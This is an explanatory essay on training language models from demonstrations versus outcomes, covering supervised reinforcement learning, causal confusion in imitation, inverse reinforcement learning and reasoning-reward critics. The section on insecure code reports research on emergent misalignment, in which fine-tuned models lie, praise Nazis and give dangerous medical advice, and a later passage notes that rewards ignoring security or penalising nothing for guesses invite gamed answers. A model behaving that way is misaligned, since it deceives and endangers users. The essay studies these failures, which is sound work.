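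*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy are equally complex. The researchers attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to a difference in complexity. Judging a summary may require a much simpler rule than writing one, and simpler rules take fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple judging rule.

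In the bound for behaviour cloning in the previous section, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The natural logarithm is 13.8 for a million policies and 6.9 for a thousand judges, so by this rough estimate, learning the judge takes about half as many examples as learning the policy. The language model still has to find good summaries, but this takes computation instead of human judgements.

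Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on summaries of Reddit posts, using small Pythia language models. Training on newly written summaries beat training only on the original comparisons, even with the same loss function. They then changed the task so that judging a summary was no longer much easier than writing one. In one version, the summaries were two words long, so writing one was about as easy as judging it. In another, the score measured overlap with a particular human summary, so a judge had to know almost as much as a writer. In both versions, training on new summaries no longer had an advantage, as the explanation predicts.

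These experiments are good evidence for the explanation on one kind of task. However, both methods learned from comparisons between summaries, so the experiments didn't compare reinforcement learning with imitation of written demonstrations. They also used a learned judge. The argument should apply even more strongly to mathematics with known answers, where the developer already has an exact check, but the experiments didn't test that.

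The explanation fits the card game well. Checking whether an expression equals 24 takes one line of arithmetic, but finding the expression may take many tries. A demonstration that gives only the finished expression leaves out this search. When Lin and colleagues added written reasoning, the demonstrations also showed how to search, and fine-tuning on them matched training on outcomes.

Being able to check answers easily helps only if the model sometimes produces an answer that passes. On the hardest problems, where all its attempts fail, the developer may still have an expert's solution, but needs a way to use it without making the model copy every token.

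### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2025 paper by Deng, Hsu and colleagues at Google Cloud and UCLA, describes a method (SRL) that compares the model's next step with the expert's. SRL is closer to Samuel's book learning than any other current method for training language models. Like Samuel's program, it continues from the expert's choice regardless of what the learner chose, but it lets the model reason freely before choosing.

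The method has four parts.

1. A language model rewrites an expert solution as a list of steps, each with a short title such as "Isolate x". A solution with N steps provides N − 1 training problems.
2. The learner sees the original problem and the expert's steps up to some point. It also sees the title of the next step, which the researchers found helpful.
3. It writes whatever private reasoning it likes, followed by its version of the next step.
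4. The program compares only that step with the expert's and gives a reward for their similarity. GRPO then uses the rewards from eight attempts to update the model.

The similarity reward is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the parts that match. To find the matches, the program takes the longest stretch of text that the steps share, then looks for further matches to the left and right of it. Identical steps get a reward of 1 and steps with nothing in common get 0. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

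Suppose the expert wrote "x=12/4=3". Counting characters gives these rewards.

| Model's step | Matching characters, M | Total length, T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x=12/4=3 | 8 | 16 | 1.00 |
| x=12/4=4 | 7 | 16 | 0.88 |
| x=3 | 3 | 11 | 0.55 |

The wrong answer in the second row gets a higher reward than the correct one in the third, because the reward measures how closely the text resembles the expert's. This is a disadvantage compared with checking the answer. The advantage is that eight imperfect attempts will usually resemble the expert's step to different degrees, so GRPO has different rewards to compare even when none is correct.

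The private reasoning isn't scored separately, but GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so reasoning that tends to lead to expert-like steps becomes more probable, whatever its wording. Behaviour cloning on the expert's reasoning would instead train the model to reproduce the expert's exact words.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The averages below cover seven scores because three of the sets are scored twice, once on the model's most probable answer and once as an average over 32 sampled answers.

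| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome rewards | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome rewards | 17.4 |
| R³ | 26.6 |
| SRL | 26.9 |
| SRL, then outcome rewards | 28.3 |

R³ also uses expert solutions. It starts the learner near the end of one, where a correct answer is easy to reach, and gradually moves the starting point back. It rewards only the final answer.

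The paper gives SRL's average as 27.6, but the seven scores average 26.9, only 0.3 points ahead of R³. This lead means very little, because solving one more problem on a 30-problem AIME test would raise the average by almost half a point. The gap of more than ten points between SRL and fine-tuning is much more convincing. It shows that the same expert solutions can help or harm a model depending on how training uses them, at least with a small model and only 1,000 difficult problems.

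A version of SRL that compared complete solutions with the expert's, instead of comparing them step by step, averaged 25.9. SRL also discards training problems on which the eight rewards are nearly equal. Without this filter, its average was 24.7, practically the same as with no training. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SRL followed by outcome rewards raised the average from 16.4 to 19.5, while outcome rewards alone raised it to 17.7.

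The researchers also applied SRL to software repair, where a step is a command such as a search through the project's files. They used about 134,000 steps from 5,000 successful repair sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told which files to edit, the trained 7-billion-parameter model fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 5.8% before training. When it also had to find the files, it fixed 8.6%, up from 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned model, scored 8.4% and 4.2% in the same two settings. It began from the same base model but learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

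SRL needs expert solutions that divide naturally into steps, and a learner already good enough to produce sensible attempts. Like behaviour cloning, it gives the learner no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because every training position follows correct expert steps. Outcome training provides that practice, which may partly explain why adding it afterwards helped.

### Demonstrations first, outcomes second

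Developers usually train large models on demonstrations first and then on outcomes. The main practical reason for this order is that reinforcement learning can't reward success the model never achieves, or an answer the checker can't parse. Lin and colleagues had to fine-tune their models for ten steps before the models received any useful reward.

A model that is already capable may not need to imitate solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without that step, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. It then combined the model's correct solutions with other material into the 800,000 examples that it also used for distillation, fine-tuned on those, and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning.

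The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a similar sequence for Alibaba's largest models. Alibaba kept the first stage of fine-tuning small so as not to limit what the model could learn afterwards. Reinforcement learning on only 3,995 problems then raised the flagship model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. Another stage of fine-tuning taught the model to answer with or without lengthy reasoning, and a final stage of reinforcement learning covered more general tasks.

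Experiments on smaller models support keeping the first stage, fine-tuning, short. Chu and colleagues could not repair a model that had been fine-tuned too much. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the model fine-tuned before outcome training scored seven points lower than the one that skipped fine-tuning.

Complete human demonstrations are scarce for tasks that require tools, such as web searches. According to Sang and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot therefore trained its Kimi K2 model on large numbers of artificially generated tool-use demonstrations, then added several stages of reinforcement learning.

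Models can also learn from outcomes first and then produce demonstrations for another model. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. These specialists generated the demonstrations used to fine-tune a single general model. The fine-tuned model was slightly weaker than the specialists in their own areas, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

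## When the expert's reasons are not represented

In the three-move game, the expert played A, which keeps his pieces mobile, instead of B, which wins a piece. Suppose he did so because A leads to a forced win many moves later. Neither material nor mobility shows a forced win, so training can only change the weights on those two features. One softmax step lowers the weight on material from 1.0 to 0.95 and raises the weight on mobility from 0.1 to 0.37. Later the program has to choose between winning a piece for nothing and a quiet move with a mobility of 3. The old weights scored these moves 1.0 and 0.3, but the new ones score them 0.95 and 1.10. The program turns down the piece because training on a correct move taught it to overvalue mobility in general.

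This can happen whenever the expert's choice depends on a hidden cause, which is something that influenced him but is absent from the learner's input or features. Training then credits whatever visible feature tends to accompany the hidden cause. In the simplest setting, a least-squares fit with one visible feature, the learned weight is

w + v·k

where w is the true value of the feature, v is the value of the hidden cause, and k is how much the hidden cause increases, on average, with each unit of the feature. Suppose a unit of mobility is worth 0.1, a forced win is worth 10, and each unit of mobility raises the chance of a forced win by 3 percentage points. The learned weight is then 0.1 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.4. More games would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

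A weight of 0.4 predicts the expert's moves better than 0.1, because the mobile positions in his games contain more forced wins. But when the program chooses its own moves, that weight makes it favor mobility even in positions that offer no such win. Comparing positions after a short search, as Bonanza did, helps if the expert's reason is an exchange of captures that the search can reach, but not if it is a distant plan.

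### The brake light

Sometimes the expert's reason is in the input, but the learner relies on something else that predicts the expert's choices just as well. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

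For example, suppose the camera records ten images a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The light comes on one image after he starts braking and goes off one image after he stops. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on disagrees with him on only 2 of every 600 images, so it agrees with him 99.7% of the time. But when this policy drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

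*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities. In the recordings, braking has a probability close to 1 given that the light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand, braking would be no more likely than usual, because the light doesn't cause the driver to brake. Behaviour cloning learns the first probability, but a driver needs the second. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to a coincidence between the current action and earlier ones.

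De Haan and colleagues used simpler tasks, training networks to imitate experts in two simulated control problems and three Atari games, including Pong. In one version of each task, the input also contained the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the previous action in the control problems, and the game screens were unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

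All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. Networks that were not given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but also the lower score in play. An expert often repeats the last action, so a network can predict the expert well by copying it. When the network itself plays, the last action is its own, and copying it means repeating whatever it started with.

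The researchers added the misleading number on purpose, so these experiments show that the fault can occur but not how common it is. The fault differs from ordinary compounding errors, in which the learner reaches positions it was not trained on. Here the learner can fail in a familiar position, such as a road with a pedestrian on it, because it relies on the wrong part of the image.

### Information that only the expert had

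A learner can't use a reason that is missing from its input. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a program that learns to drive from drone recordings of highway traffic. The drones record the cars' positions and speeds. The human driver also watches the tail light of the car in front, which the drones can't see.

They reduce this to an example in which every variable has only two values. Z is the visible traffic, L is the tail light and X is the driver's choice. The driver always makes the right choice and earns a reward of 1.

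| Visible traffic, Z | Tail light, L | Right choice, X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the driver chooses 1 half the time and 0 half the time, whatever the visible traffic. A program that perfectly copies these frequencies chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when imitation is safe. Behaviour cloning works if the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. It can also work if the learner sees less. For example, if the tail light influences the driver but doesn't affect how well each choice turns out, a learner that copies his choices from the visible traffic alone will earn the same reward as he does. In general, imitation requires a set of visible inputs such that, once their values are known, the expert's choice is related to the reward only through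 its consequences. This condition is both sufficient and necessary when we know only which things influence which.

When the condition fails, the learner can sometimes still match the expert's average result by using the recorded frequencies. In another two-valued example, the expert earns 0.82 on average with the help of something the learner can't see, and a policy that always makes the same choice also earns 0.82. The learner can work this out from the records if they also show the intermediate effects of each choice. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the conditions to a series of choices. In one of its examples, a program learns to drive from video without sound, so it has no record of the car horns that the drivers responded to.

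In a series of choices, missing information can also lead a learner to misread its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) start *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, opens each box with probability 0.5. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in its training data contained one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

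Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator isn't told which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

| | Probability that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|
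| At the start | 20% |
| After playing it, if the model treats the choice as the expert's | 60% |
| After also winning nothing | 33% |
| After winning nothing, if the model ignores its own choice as evidence | 8% |

Machine 3's probability rises from 20% to 33% after a loss that should have lowered it, because the model treats its own choice as an expert's, and an expert's decision to play the machine would be strong evidence in its favour. In one simulated run, the imitator played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Two of three such runs settled on a wrong machine. In three other runs, the model treated its choices as its own and learned only from their results, and by the end it was mostly playing the best machine. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the two groups differ.

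### Insecure code without a stated purpose

An expert's purpose can also be missing from the record. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on programming requests and answers. The answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

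Two control datasets helped to isolate the cause.

| Dataset | Request | Code in the answer | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming task | Insecure, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure | None found |
| Educational | Asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | None found |

The insecure and educational datasets contain the same answers, so the difference between them must come from the requests. The original researchers suggested that a harmless reason lets the answer make sense without malicious intent. Without that reason, training can make insecure code more likely either by changing only how the model writes code or by making its answers in general more like those of someone who wants to harm the user.

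The size of the effect depends on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original study reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation for the effect of a stated reason. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure training example and left it out when testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The instruction makes the insecure answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This fits the softmax update, in which an improbable choice changes the weights more than a probable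 one.

The content of the instruction mattered. Telling the model that its code often had subtle errors also reduced the misbehaviour, but a similar instruction that mentioned only writing code did not. However, intent to harm can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on unusual but harmless artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Their instruction reduced the misbehaviour in that case too.

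Later tests showed that a harmless reason doesn't always remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning a class and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the reworded questions. In GPT-4.1, the stated reason seems to have confined much of the misbehaviour to similar requests instead of preventing it.

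Schreiber and Goldstein tested how widely the original effect occurs. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, training each twice with different random seeds. They tested for misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences and counted a model as affected only if it did significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three more were affected once.

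The misbehaviour appeared late in training. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. That may be too optimistic, because standard tests can miss misbehaviour that only certain prompts bring out. When they tested the models with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, though the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

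### Confident answers without the writer's knowledge

When a person writes a demonstration answer to a factual question, the answer depends on what that person knows. The training data includes the question and the answer but not how sure the writer was, and the language model may not have learned the fact. Researchers have long suspected that such demonstrations teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the answer. This could be one source of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

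Early imitations of ChatGPT seemed to support the suspicion. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers sounded fluent and confident, and human raters liked them, but they were often wrong about facts. More imitation data brought their style closer to ChatGPT's but didn't make them better at answering factual questions. This isn't a general limit on imitation, because later models learned much more from their teachers, as DeepSeek's distilled models did in mathematics. A student model can reuse a procedure it learns from detailed reasoning, but it can't work out other people's birthplaces from learning one person's.

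Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the suspicion on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked it each question many times, with different examples in the prompt and some randomness in the answers. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

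The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy, in percent, closely followed the formula

36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

where K is the number of known facts it had learned to answer correctly in training, as a share of the whole dataset, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6. Learning the other half as well lowers this to 36.4. The harm was greatest when every training fact was unknown. The model then got 95.6% of the test facts it had originally known best right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learned the whole dataset.

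Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm, but not why. If imitation teaches the model to answer without knowledge, any unknown facts should do similar damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this prediction in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They first reproduced the earlier result, with accuracy on facts the model had known falling by about 15 percentage points. They then taught models invented facts about places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42".

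The realistic names made the models forget real facts, and the forgetting increased with the number of new facts. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning about an invented city changes what the model has stored about similar real ones. A general habit of answering without knowledge can't explain why the names caused more forgetting than the codes.

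This weakens the original result as evidence that hidden knowledge causes hallucinations. But Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. The suspicion is mainly about questions the model could never answer, and their experiment doesn't show whether imitation makes it more likely to invent answers to those. Models may also become more likely to invent answers without training on demonstrations. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models became overconfident in false statements about unfamiliar people as soon as they began to learn facts about the people in their training data.

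A language model can also treat its own output as evidence, much as the slot-machine imitator did. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu without having seen the menu. When a person writes such a sentence, it is good evidence, because the person has usually read the menu. If the assistant treats its own sentence the same way, it will keep offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. The risk is small unless the model has to guess facts that the conversation doesn't contain.

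### Does more data or richer input solve it?

More data or a richer input sometimes solves these problems, depending on why the expert's reason is missing. In the brake light example, more driving data can help because the light is still off each time the driver starts to brake. A policy that relies on the light gives braking a low probability at that moment, and the logarithmic loss penalises this heavily. But ordinary driving contains few such moments, so recordings of sudden stops would help more than the same number of hours on an empty road.

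Giving the learner more information can make this fault worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a network given only the current scene with one also given the car's recent path.

| Input | Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
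| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The network that was also given the recent path predicted the expert better but drove worse. The numbers of collisions varied widely, so the difference in collisions is uncertain on its own, but the network also did worse on the other driving measures. The recent path contains useful information about speed and direction, but it also shows what the driver has just been doing, which is an easy way to predict what he will do next.

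Even with unlimited recordings from the same drones, the choices of the driver who sees a tail light would look random to the learner. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about their imitators, whose difficulty is "not a problem of data sparsity" and would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence. A camera that recorded the tail light would solve the problem.

Adding a different input might not make up for the missing one. In a variation by Zhang and colleagues, the drones also record whether the car to the left brakes. The driver ignores that car, but its braking helps to predict his choices because it responds to the same tail light. It also responds to the weather, which affects the reward. A program that uses the left car as a substitute for the tail light therefore lets the weather influence its choices, unlike the driver. When the researchers trained an imitator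 without the left car, its distribution of rewards was almost identical to the driver's, at a distance of 0.0018. With the left car included, the distance was 0.2937. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) also warns that giving the imitator more of the context can make it worse.

Adding a stated reason to the input helped most with the insecure code. Mixing good examples in with the insecure ones was less effective than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the prompt asked the models to format their answers as a piece of Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. The good examples had taught the models to behave well in conversation but had much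 less effect on their behavior when a request looked like programming.

### When agreement hides the fault and results reveal it

A high agreement rate can hide these faults because the misleading feature still occurs together with the real reason in the expert's positions. Testing on new recordings doesn't help, because they contain the same correlation. In the brake light example, a policy that never brakes for a pedestrian would score 99.7% on any number of new recordings of the same driver.

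The agreement rate also hides a fault that matters only occasionally. Suppose that in positions where the expert can win a piece, the expert does so nine times out of ten, and otherwise plays a quiet move that wins by force. A program that can't detect the forced win learns to give the quiet move a probability of 0.1. If it always plays the most probable move, it agrees with the expert in 90% of these positions and misses every forced win.

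A low agreement rate doesn't show what the fault is either. The program that has no input for the tail light agrees with the driver only half the time, but his choices would look the same in its data if he considered both options equally good and picked one at random. In the insecure-code experiment, a model could reproduce the training answers perfectly, and the programmer would find the misbehaviour only by asking it about something else.

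Results reveal the brake-light fault quickly, because a car that never brakes will crash. De Haan and colleagues used results to find which parts of the input the expert had relied on. They trained one network to imitate him with random parts of its input switched off, then let it play whole episodes with different parts available. The total reward showed which parts helped. In the two control problems, this identified the right parts after tens of episodes. In Pong, it removed the harm done by the misleading number. They also tried asking the expert what he would do in positions where versions of the network using different parts of the input disagreed. This worked in the control problems but not in the Atari games. They attributed the failure to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

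Results can also show that information is missing without supplying it. The program that can't see the tail light scores 0.5 where the driver scores 1, so its designers can tell that something is wrong. Reinforcement learning wouldn't improve its score, because every policy based only on the visible traffic scores 0.5. In the slot machine example, by contrast, a player can discover the best machine from the payouts because it stays the same from round to round.

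Some faults don't affect the measured result. If a program is rewarded for writing code that passes tests of what the code does, and none of the tests checks security, insecure code that passes them earns the full reward. For factual questions, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else exposes false answers but encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A penalty of more than about 0.11 for a wrong answer would make admitting ignorance the better choice.

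In the three-move game, learning from results would correct the false rule but not teach the program the true reason. A program that keeps turning down free pieces will lose games, and those losses will lower the weight on mobility. But it will also lose some games after playing A, even when A did lead to a forced win, because it can't find the moves that complete the win. Those losses also count against A, so the program goes back to taking the piece.

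## Ways to recover or supply the expert's reasons

When the record doesn't show why an expert made a move, a program's designers can infer his goal from his choices, have a model write reasons that would explain them, or ask him. The first two methods start from what is already on record, so neither can add a missing fact such as the state of a tail light.

### Inferring the goal from the choices

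Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. The inferred goal can be useful in new situations, as when a driver's turns don't help in another city but his wish to arrive quickly still applies.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible. In Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the condition is that, for every position and every alternative,

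average V after the expert's choice ≥ average V after the alternative

V is the total reward the expert would collect from the next position onward by following his policy, with later rewards usually counting less. The average covers the positions that a choice might lead to. This condition resembles the inequality in comparison training, but using it also requires knowing where each choice leads.

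Many rewards satisfy the condition. Suppose a woman always walks to work through a park, although the main road is just as short.

| Reward for the park | Reward for the road | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She likes the park |
| 0 | −1 | She dislikes the road |
| 5 | 4 | She likes both, the park more |
| 0 | 0 | She doesn't care |

All four rewards explain her walks, but the last would explain any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also points out this problem. The differences between the rewards matter when circumstances change. If the park closes and a riverside path with a reward of 0 opens, she should take either route under the first row, the path under the second, and the road under the third. Ng and Russell chose among candidate rewards by looking for the one under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin.

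The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, has mostly replaced this approach. It assumes that people choose better paths more often, but not always:

probability of a path = e^(reward of the path) / [sum over all paths of e^(reward)]

This is the softmax function applied to whole paths instead of single moves. If the woman takes the park on nine mornings out of ten, its reward must exceed the road's by log 9, or about 2.2. A reward of zero everywhere is ruled out because it would give an even split, but 2.2 for the park and 0 for the road fit as well as 0 and −2.2. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the training step is again the expert's features minus the expected features, now summed along each path. For a task that lasts one move, this is the same as behaviour cloning with a softmax policy.

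In longer tasks, knowing the expert's goal can make up for some missing reasons. In the three-move game, a program given the expert's goal of winning can find the forced win behind his choice of A if it searches far enough. But it can't find the driver's reason this way, because he responds to a tail light that is missing from the program's data. He makes each choice half the time regardless of the traffic in the data, so the maximum-entropy method would give both choices the same reward.

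### Separating goals from mistakes

The maximum-entropy method treats mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Nearly all backgammon experts used to make the mistake of leaving a checker exposed when playing certain opening rolls. A program that assumed their play was sensible apart from random errors would infer that they valued exposed checkers.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a program can infer about a person's preferences if it assumes nothing about the kind of mistakes the person makes. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Several different pairs of reward and planner would lead a chess player to play exactly the same games.

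| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | He picks the moves that seem to serve his goal, with some blind spots |
| To lose | He picks the moves that seem to defeat his goal, with the same blind spots |
| Nothing | He plays these moves whatever his goal |
| To play exactly these moves | He does whatever earns an immediate reward |

A program that adopted the second description and tried to help him would lose his games on purpose. Watching him for longer wouldn't correct it, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the program already knows what he would do in every position. This makes the problem worse than the one with the woman in the park, whose preferences become clearer when her routes change.

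The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In any reasonable programming language, all three unwanted descriptions are short by this measure. The second is about as short as the sensible first one, because turning the first into the second takes little more than two minus signs. The last two are close to the shortest possible, because they need only a program that reproduces the moves, plus a line or so.

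The claim that the sensible description is longer than the shortest possible one is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible description would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. But the behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it may use a goal and a flawed planner. If so, the sensible description could be the shortest. The argument may also count against using simplicity in physics, since one could replace the laws of physics with the single law that everything happens exactly as it did, and few scientists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

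This reply works well against the conjecture but less well against the minus signs. Even if the description with the right goal is the shortest, it is shorter by only a few symbols, and a different programming language could reverse the order. The comparison with physics is also limited, because a program can predict a person's behaviour without separating his goals from his mistakes, but it has to separate them to improve on that behaviour in the way he would want.

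Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs some "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are. A follow-up, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that such assumptions can get around the problem by narrowing the search to a reasonable reward. In chess, assuming that players usually try to win is enough, but an equally safe assumption about what a person wants from an assistant is much harder to find.

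### R-AIRL: a critic trained on written reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the idea to solutions that include the expert's written reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a policy to write solutions and, at the same time, a critic to score them. The policy receives more reward when the critic scores its reasoning higher.

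A critic that only had to tell the expert's text from the model's could do so by style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore sort the examples mainly by their answers. The positive group contains the expert's solutions and any of the model's that reach the same final answer. The negative group contains the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's with errors added, such as a changed number. At a given token, the critic estimates the probability D that the reasoning so far belongs to the positive group. The reward is

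log D − log(1 − D)

which is 0 when D is 0.5, about 1.39 when D is 0.8, and −1.39 when D is 0.2. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last. GRPO then compares eight solutions to each problem by their average scores. It still gives every token in a solution the same credit, so even with a score for every token, the policy isn't trained to correct one step in particular.

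The version that scored only the last token usually performed best. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and with rewards for correct answers. People wrote the solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while language models wrote the reasoning for MMLU-Pro and for the medical questions in MedReason.

| Test | Model | Fine-tuning (%) | R-AIRL (%) | Outcome rewards (%) |
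|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

On GSM8K, R-AIRL was clearly better than fine-tuning. On the other two tests, it was better in four of six comparisons, but always by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Scoring every token could sharply reduce accuracy, as when Qwen2.5-7B fell to 38.4% on GSM8K.

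Outcome rewards did better in all nine comparisons, so it is unclear when R-AIRL would be useful. Fanconi and colleagues present it as a method for tasks that can't be checked automatically, but matching the expert's final answer is very close to an automatic check. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K was 56% with answer matching and 31% without it. For a developer who trusts the expert's answers and can match them, rewarding the matches directly is simpler. If the answers are too open-ended to match, the critic loses the information it depended on most.

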